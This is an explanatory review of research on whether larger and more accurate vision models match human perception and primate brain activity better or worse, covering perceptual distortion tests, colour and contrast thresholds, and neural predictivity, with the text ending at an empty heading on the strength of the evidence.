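# Do vision models become more human-like as they scale? The inverted-U account of alignment with human perception

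## What it means for a vision model to see as humans do

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and produces a label, a caption, a set of object outlines, or another image. Since 2012, engineers have made these models far more accurate, mostly by enlarging them and training them on more images. In vision science, human alignment is how closely a model's responses or internal representations match those of people on the same images. Researchers disagree about how alignment changes as models improve. Their answers can be drawn as three curves on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and human alignment on the vertical axis.

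The curve could keep rising, level off, or follow an inverted U. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks and found that alignment kept rising for behaviour, meaning which objects a network confuses with which. In the same networks, the match with recordings from primate brains rose and then levelled off. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue for an inverted U, in which human alignment rises (the convergence phase), peaks at a turning point, and then falls (the divergence phase). Early work had found that more accurate networks also predicted brain activity better, and they estimate that this stopped being true near 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the field's standard test. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better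 ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, had already found an inverted U for small image distortions.

Gokce and Schrimpf fitted formulas to their two curves, in which behavioural alignment keeps rising with training compute while brain alignment levels off. Let C be the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, in units of ten trillion, and let S be the alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match. The fitted formulas are S = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06) for behaviour and S = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16) for the brain. Under these formulas, increasing compute a hundredfold, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, raises the behavioural score from about 0.19 to 0.39 but the brain score only from about 0.35 to 0.42, and the brain score never exceeds 0.48. However, formulas of this type can keep rising or flatten out but cannot rise and then fall, so fitting them to the data cannot reveal a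 turning point.

Here, "alignment" means agreement with human perception, whereas in discussions of AI safety it often means having good values. A network could agree with people about every picture of a dog and still serve a harmful purpose. The curve matters to people who oversee vision models because they can more easily foresee a system's errors when it errs as they do. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) makes this point about models in deployment. If human alignment peaks and then falls, the most capable models may be the hardest to predict. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has sketched a curve with a similar late decline for how well people can understand them.

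### From pixels to a representation

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, combines the results, and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. This list is the layer's representation of the image.

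Representations let researchers compare a network with a person on a question the network was never trained to answer. If two photographs have similar representations, the network treats them as alike, and a researcher can check whether people do too. But a network has a representation at every layer, and the choice of layer affects how closely the network appears to match people. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the final layers best matched people's judgements of objects. They note that in earlier work, the middle layers of small networks best matched people's judgements of distorted images.

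Most vision models use one of two designs. The first, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image, so each number in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood, and each filter detects the same pattern everywhere. Later layers cover the image with a coarser grid but record more features at each position. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) introduced a small network, EfficientNet-B0, in which the grid shrinks from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7 while the values at each position grow from three colours to 1,280 features.

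*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length), adds a code for its position, and puts one extra vector at the front of the sequence. In every layer, self-attention lets each vector draw information from all the others, however far apart their patches are. After the last layer, the extra vector serves as the representation of the whole image. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, it holds 768 numbers. A vision transformer has very little built-in structure linking neighbouring pixels, which a convolutional network has in every layer, and must learn most of it from examples.

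### ImageNet as a measure of capability

Most studies in this field measure capability as accuracy on ImageNet. The full collection has more than 14 million labelled images, but the usual test uses a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had crowd workers check them. The organisers chose categories so that none contains another, and gave each photograph exactly one correct label.

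Top-1 accuracy is the share of new images for which the model's first guess matches the label, while top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its top five guesses does. Tan and Le report 79.1% top-1 and 94.4% top-5 accuracy for EfficientNet-B1, the next size up from B0. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's top-5 error in the annual ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, dropping below a trained human's rate of roughly 5% in 2015.

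That last comparison can mislead because many photographs show several objects, and a model can gain accuracy by learning which of them the labellers tended to name. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) warn in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* that the labels are noisy and that part of the recent progress may come from shortcuts in the dataset, which are cues that accompany the right label but aren't part of the object. Linsley and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using a version of the test that accepts several labels per image and has careful human scores. About 30% of the models they tested on it reached human-level accuracy.

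### Four ways to train a network

In training with labels, the oldest method used here, the network predicts an image's category, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct category more likely next time. Self-supervised training uses no labels and creates a task from the images themselves, such as filling in a hidden region or producing similar representations for two altered copies of the same photograph. DINOv2 is a well-known model trained this way. Image-text matching, the method behind CLIP, trains the network on captioned images from the web to place each image close to its own caption and far from the others. Generative training trains a network to produce images.

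Large models trained with these methods are often called foundation models. In *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe them as models that are trained on broad data, learn without hand-made labels, and are easy to reuse on many tasks.

A curve that holds for one method of measuring alignment may not hold for another. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compared 25 image generators with 12 encoders, which are networks that represent images but do not generate them. Larger generators generally came closer to people's judgements. The encoders ranged from 20 million to 8.1 billion parameters, and their size had almost no correlation with human alignment on a test about lighting (−0.11) and a modest positive correlation on another test (0.38).

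### What goes on the horizontal axis

Talk of "bigger" or "better" models runs together five quantities:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable weights
- the amount of training data
- the training compute, meaning the arithmetic operations spent on training
- accuracy on a task
- release date

The first three are forms of scale, accuracy is a measure of capability, and the date is only a proxy for the other four. All five have tended to rise together, which makes them hard to separate. *CogGym* (2026), which compared models with people on text, image and video tasks, found that larger models fit human answers better, but cautions that the larger models also tend to be newer.

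Adding parameters without adding data can lower a model's capability. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone, ViT-Large, with 307 million parameters, did worse than ViT-Base, with 86 million. With 14 million training images the two performed about equally, and the larger model showed its full advantage only with some 300 million. Gokce and Schrimpf held other conditions fixed and found that adding data raised human alignment more than adding parameters did. They estimate that the best use of ten times the compute is about five times the data and only twice the parameters.

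The choice of axis can reverse a result. The table below lists parameter counts from Tan and Le alongside accuracies from Muttenthaler and colleagues, who tested two sets of trained weights for the same architecture, ResNet-152. Odd-one-out accuracy is how often a model picks the same image as people when asked which of three does not belong. Here it is measured after applying a fitted linear adjustment to the model's representations.

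| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 7.8 million | 79.84% | 51.30% |
| ResNet-152, weights A | 60 million | 79.29% | 56.04% |
| ResNet-152, weights B | 60 million | 82.28% | 50.74% |

In the top two rows, ResNet-152 has more parameters than EfficientNet-B1 but lower accuracy, and its human alignment is almost five points higher. Between these two networks, alignment therefore rises with increasing parameters and falls with increasing accuracy. Weights B have the same number of parameters as weights A, but their accuracy is three points higher and their human alignment is more than five points lower. Three networks cannot establish a trend, but they show why a study of size and a study of accuracy may reach opposite conclusions from the same models.

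### Yardsticks, ceilings and frontiers

The vertical axis varies as well. Five yardsticks carry most of the evidence:

- Perceptual Score is the agreement between a network's distances and people's choice of which of two distorted patches is closer to the original.
- Neural predictivity is how well a model's activations, after a fitted linear mapping, predict recorded brain responses to new images.
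- Attribution-map agreement is the overlap between the image regions that most affect a model's decision and those that people consider important.
- Odd-one-out accuracy, the measure in the table, tests whether a model groups objects as people do.
- Error consistency is how far a model and people fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

A raw score on any of these is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with each other. Suppose 25 people look at a knife, a table and a candelabra, and 15 of them pick the table as the odd one out, 6 the knife and 4 the candelabra. A model has to give one answer, so it can agree with at most 60% of them, by picking the table. This best achievable score is the human ceiling. For the odd-one-out test, the psychologists who built the dataset collected 25 answers on each of 1,000 triplets and found a ceiling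 of 67.22%. Guessing gives 33.3%, so the score of 56.04% in the table covers about two thirds of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

Studies deal with ceilings in different ways. Fel and colleagues split their participants into two groups, found that the groups' maps of important regions correlated at 0.66, and divided every model's score by that number. A model they call 38% aligned therefore has a raw correlation with people of about 0.25. The ceiling can differ even for a single dataset. For the distortion test, Kumar and colleagues give 73.9%, whereas *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) gives 83%, probably because the two figures cover different sets of distortions. A score of 50% on one measure is therefore not comparable with 50% on another, and comparisons across measures are mainly limited to the shape of the curve.

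Several of these studies describe that shape with a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both capability and human alignment. Three networks from Fel and colleagues' comparison of attribution maps illustrate this. BagNet33 has 63% accuracy on ImageNet and 22% human alignment. DenseNet-121 has about 76% accuracy, by Muttenthaler and colleagues' measurement, and 38% human alignment. ConvNeXt has 85.8% accuracy and 22% human alignment. DenseNet-121 beats BagNet33 on both measures, so BagNet33 is not on the frontier. DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt both stay on it, because DenseNet-121 is more aligned and ConvNeXt is more accurate.

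A Pareto frontier of accuracy and human alignment always slopes down, even for a random cloud of points, because it excludes any model that is both less accurate and less aligned than another. The slope therefore doesn't prove that greater accuracy reduces alignment. The frontier's starting point, its most aligned model, is more informative. If that model were also the most accurate, the frontier would consist of it alone and there would be no sign of a peak. In Fel and colleagues' data, the frontier starts at DenseNet-121, about ten points of accuracy below the most accurate model, and human alignment drops by 16 points from there to ConvNeXt.

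Linsley and colleagues use the term "Pareto frontier" more loosely. They fit their trend lines to the models that best predict brain data, and these lines include a rising part, which a strict Pareto frontier cannot have. Their inverted U is therefore a claim about how well the best models predict brain data at each level of accuracy, and typical models may follow a different curve.

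## Judging small image distortions

The earliest clear inverted U comes from the task of deciding which of two damaged copies of an image looks more like the original. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human answers to this question in a dataset named BAPPS. They wanted a better way to check software that compresses, repairs or generates images. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly because blurring a photograph changes most pixels only slightly but looks bad to people.

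### How the BAPPS test works

Each item starts with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels cut from a photograph, and software makes two distorted copies of it. Some distortions are ordinary edits such as noise, blur, colour shifts, small warps and JPEG compression. Others imitate the flaws that neural networks leave in images. The rest are the outputs of real programs that sharpen images, colour them, remove blur from video or fill in missing video frames. A person picks the copy that looks closer to the original, which takes about three seconds. Five people judge each item in the test sets. Zhang and colleagues kept the patches small so that people would respond to colour and texture, with little influence from what the picture shows.

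A network can take the same test without extra training. It processes all three patches, and a researcher compares its representations at several layers. At layer l, the representation is a grid of H by W positions with a list of numbers at each position. The researcher scales each list to length 1, takes the squared difference between the two images' lists at each position, averages over positions, and adds up the layers:

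d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖y_{l,h,w} − y⁰_{l,h,w}‖²

Here x is the original, x₀ is one distorted copy, and y and y⁰ are their scaled lists. Let d₀ and d₁ be the distances from the original to the two copies, and let p be the share of raters who chose copy 1. The network's score on an item is p if d₁ is smaller, 1 − p if d₀ is smaller, and 0.5 for a tie. The Perceptual Score is the average of these scores over all items, multiplied by 100.

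If four of five raters choose copy 1, p is 0.8. A network that places copy 1 closer to the original scores 0.8, and one that places copy 0 closer scores 0.2. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Networks' scores are close together because a network usually scores above 0 when it disagrees with most raters and often scores below 1 when it agrees with them.

### Two human ceilings

Published human ceilings for BAPPS differ because they cover different parts of it. Zhang and colleagues report human scores for each of six test sets. People score 80.8 on ordinary edits and 84.4 on network flaws. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* rounds the average of these two scores, 82.6, to 83. On the four sets made by real programs, people average only 69.5. The average over all six sets is 73.9, which is the right comparison for the study by Kumar and colleagues because they used all six.

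Both figures estimate how well one randomly chosen rater would do, which is below the highest possible score. When p is 0.8, such a rater picks copy 1 with probability 0.8 and scores 0.8, or picks copy 0 with probability 0.2 and scores 0.2. The expected score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A network that always sided with the majority would score 0.8 on the same item, and Kumar and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that the overall limit for such a network is about 80.

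The human score is also somewhat too high, because the formula compares each rater with a group that includes that rater. Five people tossing coins would score 60. The human score on video deblurring is 67.1, so those raters agreed only a little more than they would by chance. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) gives the small number of raters as one reason models score lower on BAPPS than on PieAPP, a similar dataset with up to 40 answers per item.

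### An inverted U across 722 networks

Zhang and colleagues tested early networks. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, scored 68.9, an untrained network scored 64.3, and the best traditional formula scored 63.8. Among networks similar to AlexNet, those that were better at recognising objects also tended to agree more with people (correlation 0.64). Zhang and colleagues concluded that features good for one visual task tend to be good for others. If that held generally, later and more accurate networks should have scored higher than AlexNet.

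Kumar and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers do not always judge small distortions more as people do. They trained 722 networks on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches, because enlarging the patches to suit an ordinary network can blur away the distortions. Networks are less accurate on such small images. EfficientNet-B5 reached 66.3%, whereas the smaller EfficientNet-B1 reaches 79.1% on full-size images. These accuracies are therefore not comparable with the 70% at which Linsley and colleagues place the turning point for brain data.

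With standard settings, the more accurate networks agreed less with people. ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, had 52.0% accuracy and a Perceptual Score of 68.5, while the more accurate EfficientNet-B5 scored 67.2. Kumar and colleagues then tried much shallower ResNets, and ResNet-6 scored 69.1, just above AlexNet. Going below six layers reduced both accuracy and the Perceptual Score. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200 had similar Perceptual Scores, though their accuracies were 45 points apart. Past the peak, the correlation between accuracy and Perceptual Score was −0.84. Across all 722 networks, those with the best Perceptual Scores had accuracies between 20% and 40%.

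They also took five networks and changed one training or design setting at a time. The table shows each network's standard score and the largest gain from three of these changes.

| Network | Standard score | Narrower layers | Different weight decay | Shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
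| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

Training time gives the most convincing curve because the score rises and falls within individual networks as they learn, so the selection of networks cannot explain it. ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 reached their best Perceptual Scores within the first few passes through the training images, and ResNets in general peaked at accuracies of 15% to 25%. Each later jump in their accuracy came with a drop in Perceptual Score. Vision transformers peaked after about 60 passes, at accuracies of 40% to 50%.

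Shrinking a network had a similar effect. ResNet-6 and ResNet-50 agreed most with people when their layers were a quarter of the usual width. ViT-B/8 did so at 6% of its usual width or, in a separate test, with only two layers. Changing the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, produced the same trade-off. For most of the networks, the standard penalty gave the highest accuracy and the lowest Perceptual Score, and raising or lowering it reduced accuracy but improved agreement with people.

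Two settings did not fit the pattern. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, lowered both accuracy and the Perceptual Score. Increasing label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain about each label, lowered the Perceptual Scores of ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 but changed accuracy too little to reveal any curve.

These differences are small. The score drops by 1.9 points from ResNet-6 to EfficientNet-B5, or about two votes in every hundred. An untrained network scores 64.3 and a human rater 73.9. ResNet-6 closes half of that gap, while EfficientNet-B5, the more accurate network, closes about 30%. Its gain from training is therefore around two fifths smaller, but it still scores well above an untrained network. The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appears in so many separate tests. But details of the method can change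 scores by a similar amount. When Kumar and colleagues trained standard networks on full-size images and enlarged the patches to fit, the best score dropped from 69.1 to 67.6, though the inverted U remained.

### Explanations that failed

Kumar and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline and did not find it. They tested these possibilities:

- The distance formula might be at fault, since it compares images position by position and so treats a small shift as a large change. Two formulas that compare summaries of the whole image raised the scores, but the inverted U remained. Fitting the layers' weights to human answers narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8.
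- Accurate networks might keep the relevant information in only one layer. The third of the four measured layers gave the best score at every depth, and deeper networks did worse even there.
- Learning to separate 1,000 categories, some of them very similar, might push out more general features. Training on fewer categories, down to 50, narrowed the gap, but ResNet-6 stayed ahead.
- Skip connections, the shortcuts that carry information past some layers, might distort the representations. Networks without them showed the same pattern.
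- Accurate networks might depend too much on fine detail. In fact ResNet-6 depended on it more than ResNet-200 did.

This search also produced a ResNet-6 with short training, only on ImageNet, and a whole-image formula, which scored 70.2. That equals the best result of Zhang and colleagues, which came from an AlexNet trained directly on BAPPS answers. The training objective may be another cause. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a network trained partly to classify images and partly to model them did better on BAPPS than networks trained in only one of these ways.

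### Vision transformers and ratings of image quality

The decline also appears on a different dataset, TID2013, which contains 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and an average human quality rating for each of the 3,000 distorted images. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) drew on a public collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers. They measured the distance between a network's final representations of each original photograph and its distorted versions. They then used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, to check whether larger distances went with lower human ratings.

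Larger transformers agreed less with people. Raising the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images shown stayed the same. Showing the same images more often reduced agreement, most of all in the largest models, which fits the training-time result of Kumar and colleagues. These findings suggest that when more training reduces agreement, the cause is repetition rather than variety. Gokce and Schrimpf, who measured confusions between objects, found instead that extra data helped more than extra parameters did.

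Stronger data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, lowered agreement with people for every model size. Stronger regularisation, which uses methods such as dropout to try to stop a network from memorising its training images, did the same. Both usually make classifiers more accurate. Overall, the more accurate a transformer was, the less it agreed with people. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues observed only the falling side of the inverted U, perhaps because their collection contained only fully trained models.

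Their use of the final representation is a limitation. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) tested the small version of DINOv2 on TID2013 and found a correlation with human ratings of 0.784 after the first block of layers but only 0.742 at the output. Larger transformers may therefore lose agreement with human ratings mainly near the output, where they have discarded more local detail, and their earlier layers could still contain human-like information.

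### Should a good classifier ignore distortions?

A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a good classifier should give it the same label as the original. On this view, a falling Perceptual Score is a side effect of better classification and no cause for concern.

The augmentation result partly supports this objection, since augmentation trains a network to treat altered copies alike. But it cannot explain the results of Kumar and colleagues, who used no augmentation apart from cropping and flipping. The scoring method also limits the objection, because only the order of the two distances counts. Halving a network's response to every distortion would leave its Perceptual Score unchanged. Only a change in which distortions count as larger can lower the score.

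Kumar and colleagues tested whether accurate networks ignore distortions. On items where all raters agreed, they measured how much farther from the original the network placed the worse copy than the better one. If accurate networks do ignore distortions, this margin should shrink as their Perceptual Scores fall. In ResNet-200, the margin stayed roughly constant through training while the score declined, and across standard networks it was not positively correlated with the score. But the margin is an average, so it could hide a loss of sensitivity to some distortions and a gain for others.

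Saini and colleagues provide evidence that ignoring a distortion can be human-like. DINOv2's first block of layers represents each small patch of an image with 384 numbers. They calculated how strongly small changes in these numbers affect the network's final output by averaging JᵀJ over many images, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the 384 numbers. Measuring distances along only the 64 directions of change with the greatest effect raised the correlation with human ratings on TID2013 from 0.784 to 0.850. They used human ratings to choose some settings of the method, but not to find the directions.

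One photograph shows why this works. JPEG compression and colour noise changed its pixels by almost the same amount, but people minded the noise less, rating the noisy version 4.47 and the compressed one 1.66 on a scale from 0 to 9. Both changes altered the early representation, but the noise did so mostly in directions with little effect on the output. With only the 64 influential directions, the full distance was 0.516 for compression and 0.129 for noise.

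A low score can therefore result from a poor method of calculating distances from a network's representations, or from a real difference in what the network detects. The method Saini and colleagues used improved on the raw early representations in all 14 encoders they tried, from the older VGG16 to CLIP and DINOv3. They did not test whether it removes the decline in scores as accuracy rises. The alternative formulas that Kumar and colleagues tried did not remove that decline, so the way distances are calculated is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

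Even if the objection were right, it would change only whether the decline counts as a fault. People can recognise the blurred dog and still see the blur. A network whose output no longer reflects which distortions people notice has become less human-like, whether or not this makes it a worse classifier.

### Faint patterns and slight changes of colour

Vision scientists have measured how faint a pattern can be before people stop seeing it. These measurements allow more basic tests of models than ratings of damaged photographs do. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, gave 45 models nine such tests. In a typical one, the model processes a plain grey image and the same image with faint stripes, and the angle between the two representations measures how different the images are to the model. People are most sensitive to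 stripes at about two to four cycles per degree of visual angle. In a human-like model, the angle would be equally small for every pattern that people can only just see, whatever the width of its stripes.

None of the models did this. They were closer to people on masking, where a busy background makes a faint pattern harder to see. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, followed the human results fairly well, and some of their variants matched or beat ColorVideoVDP, a formula built to imitate the early stages of human vision. Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs contain many patterns on busy backgrounds but few faint patterns on plain ones, so training teaches models sensitivity only to the first kind. They had to assume a viewing distance for the models, and a different distance would shift the scores somewhat.

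Across different versions of the same model, agreement with people seemed unrelated to the model's complexity or its performance on other tasks, so Cai and colleagues' data contain no clear rise, fall or inverted U. This is compatible with the peak that Kumar and colleagues found on BAPPS, which came in very small or briefly trained networks, because the 45 models Cai and colleagues tested were all finished products. But it suggests that the decline on BAPPS is not a general loss of basic visual sensitivity in more capable models.

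In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for colour on about 50 encoders. For each of 18 reference colours, they sampled 250 colours that people cannot tell apart from it and 250 that people can. From these 500, they took the 250 that the encoder placed closest to the reference and compared them with the 250 that people cannot tell apart from it. The score is the number of colours in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The best encoder scored about 0.22. VGG16, a 2014 network, did about as well as much larger recent models, and they conclude that agreement with people is weak and does not improve with scale.

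However, choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would pick about 125 correct ones, for a score of 125/375, or 0.33, while the best encoder's score of 0.22 means only about 90 correct picks. Either the encoder did worse than chance, which would be much stranger than weak agreement, or Ehab and colleagues calculated the score differently from their description. Until someone resolves this, their comparison of old and new models is weak evidence.

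### Larger differences between images

BAPPS by design leaves out much of what makes two pictures look alike in everyday life. In *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues studied what they call mid-level similarity, which includes layout, pose, viewpoint, colour and the number of objects. They used image generators to make sets of three related pictures and asked people which of two was more like the third. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets, of which *DiffSim* (2024) used the 2,120 in the test set. Fu and colleagues then trained existing encoders on the human answers to produce a distance measure, also named DreamSim. According to *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, an MIT text on the same work, this measure depends heavily on foreground objects and meaning but also responds to colour and layout.

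Modern encoders seem to have a clearer advantage on NIGHTS than on small distortions. The September 2026 study *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* built a model of human raters on CORnet-S, a compact, brain-inspired network. The model agreed with 68.8% of human choices on BAPPS, more than any rival in the comparison. On NIGHTS, it roughly tied with DISTS, an older distance metric, and only DreamSim, which uses modern foundation models, did better.

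Comparisons by Saini and colleagues show a similar contrast. On BAPPS patches distorted by neural networks, a distance based on AlexNet agreed with 82.4% of human choices, and DreamSim, which builds on much newer networks, agreed with 82.6%. On TID2013, VSI, a hand-designed formula from 2014, had a correlation of 0.895 with human judgments, and DreamSim had 0.812. DreamSim did better on PIPAL, a dataset of outputs from image-repair and image-generation programs, with a correlation of 0.759, compared with 0.450 for VSI. These programs can add plausible but incorrect detail, which a formula designed for noise and blur handles badly.

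These results do not establish that mid-level agreement keeps rising with capability. DreamSim learned from human answers, so its success shows that modern encoders contain useful information, but not that they match people without that training. These studies also did not follow networks from low to high accuracy with other conditions fixed, as Kumar and colleagues did, so a turning point would be hard to detect.

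Agreement with people on mid-level similarity may not follow a single curve as models scale. Two photographs can match in pose but differ in lighting, so whether a person judges them similar depends on which aspect they have in mind. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) therefore names the aspect, such as lighting, pose or background, before asking people to compare images. Scale could improve agreement on some aspects and not others. For lighting, *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* found almost no relation between an encoder's size and its agreement with people.

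## Predicting activity in the visual brain

When a person judges two damaged pictures, researchers can compare only the person's final answer with a model's. Recordings of brain activity let them compare earlier stages too, by measuring how well a model's activations predict the brain's responses to the same images. This measure is called neural predictivity, and Linsley and colleagues use it in two of the three curves on which they base the inverted-U account. Other groups, using different models and recordings, have found that neural predictivity plateaus or keeps rising.

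The brain areas that recognise objects form a chain called the ventral stream. Its first area, V1, responds to edges at particular angles. Signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, where many neurons respond to particular kinds of object and keep responding when the object moves or turns. The most detailed recordings come from macaques with electrodes implanted in their brains. Human data usually come from scanners, which measure the combined activity of large numbers of neurons.

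### How neural predictivity works

An animal looks at a long series of images while electrodes record the response at each site. Neurons respond a little differently each time, so the experimenters show every image repeatedly (50 times in the most widely used recordings) and average the responses. They then run the same images through the network and save the activations of one layer.

No single activation corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researcher has to fit a mapping from the whole layer to each recording site. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per activation, and let y list a site's responses to those images. A common method, ridge regression, finds the weights w that minimise

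‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here ‖y − Xw‖² is the prediction error, and λ‖w‖² is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a regression on a layer with more activations than there are images could fit the measured responses perfectly and still fail to predict responses to new images. The public benchmark Brain-Score uses a related method that avoids this problem by first compressing the activations into a few combinations.

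The test uses images left out of the fit. Gokce and Schrimpf, for example, fitted the weights for V4 and IT on 90% of 2,560 images, correlated the predictions with the real responses to the other 10%, and repeated this ten times.

Even a perfect model could not predict the random part of a neuron's response. Researchers therefore divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, which they usually estimate from how well a site's responses agree across repeats of the same image. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which used recordings from two macaques, the median ceiling was 0.71 for monkey F and 0.83 for monkey N. At those ceilings, a raw correlation of 0.5 would give a score of 0.70 for monkey F and 0.60 for monkey N. Researchers also discard unreliable sites, but their cut-offs differ. The same study kept sites with a reliability above 0.3, whereas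 *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) required more than 0.7.

The researcher takes the median or mean score over all sites, repeats the procedure for every layer, and usually keeps the best layer. The best layer tends to be deeper for later brain areas. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the first half of a network's layers predicted V4 better, and the second half predicted IT better.

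Gokce and Schrimpf found that some untrained convolutional networks predict brain responses quite well, because their built-in structure already resembles that of the early visual system. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), AlexNet trained on ImageNet predicted V1 only modestly better than AlexNet with random weights, and hand-designed edge filters did much better than both. Scores for early areas therefore leave little room for an effect of scale, and most of the argument is about IT.

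### The early rise

For several years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted neural responses in IT better. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT while monkeys viewed 5,760 images. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces, at varying sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds.

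They then generated thousands of small networks with one to three layers. Among 2,016 networks with random designs, accuracy at categorizing the objects correlated at 0.55 with the ability to predict IT. Among 2,043 networks from an automated search for accurate designs, the correlation was 0.78. The most accurate of these were as good at predicting IT as networks from a separate search for good brain predictions, even though the search for accuracy used no brain data.

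A deeper, four-layer network explained 48.5% of the variance in IT that any model could explain, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70, because explained variance is the square of the correlation. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing 37 models with human brain scans and monkey recordings.

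But Yamins and colleagues also had evidence that the trend could not continue indefinitely. They found that the correct category labels alone predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than the four-layer network did, because IT neurons also respond to many things unrelated to category. A network that retained only the correct label would classify perfectly but predict IT poorly, so at some point beyond the networks of 2014, better classification had to stop improving predictions of IT.

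### The case for a decline

In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark and asked whether networks were becoming more or less brain-like. Across their networks, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the ability to predict IT, but the relationship was weaker among the most accurate networks. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues) describes CORnet-S, the top model on Brain-Score in 2019, as much shallower than most of its rivals.

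By 2023 the relationship seemed to have reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, took the scores of 104 models from the Brain-Score website. They found that recent gains in ImageNet accuracy came with worse predictions of neural activity in three sets of IT recordings.

They then tested 135 models on different recordings, from two monkeys that had each seen 14 photographs. The monkeys saw each photograph many times in different positions, so that every part of it fell at some point on the small region of the visual field to which the neurons respond. This showed how strongly the neurons responded to each part of each photograph. The recordings covered 63 neurons in one monkey and 32 in the other, all in face patches, which are parts of IT that respond strongly to faces.

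The researchers predicted the responses to every patch of each photograph using a mapping fitted only on the other photographs. In both monkeys, the more accurate models tended to make worse predictions. Self-supervised training, extra training data and training against adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network) did not change this. A ConvNeXt network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9% accuracy.

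In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues added newer models and located the turning point. On Brain-Score, predictions of IT improved until models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. The best models at that point explained about half of the variance. In a second comparison, which used hundreds of models from a public library, the trend reversed at TResNet, a 2020 version of the older ResNet design. EVA-02, a 2023 model that beats people on a carefully checked version of ImageNet, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed to run on phones.

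#### How strong the evidence is

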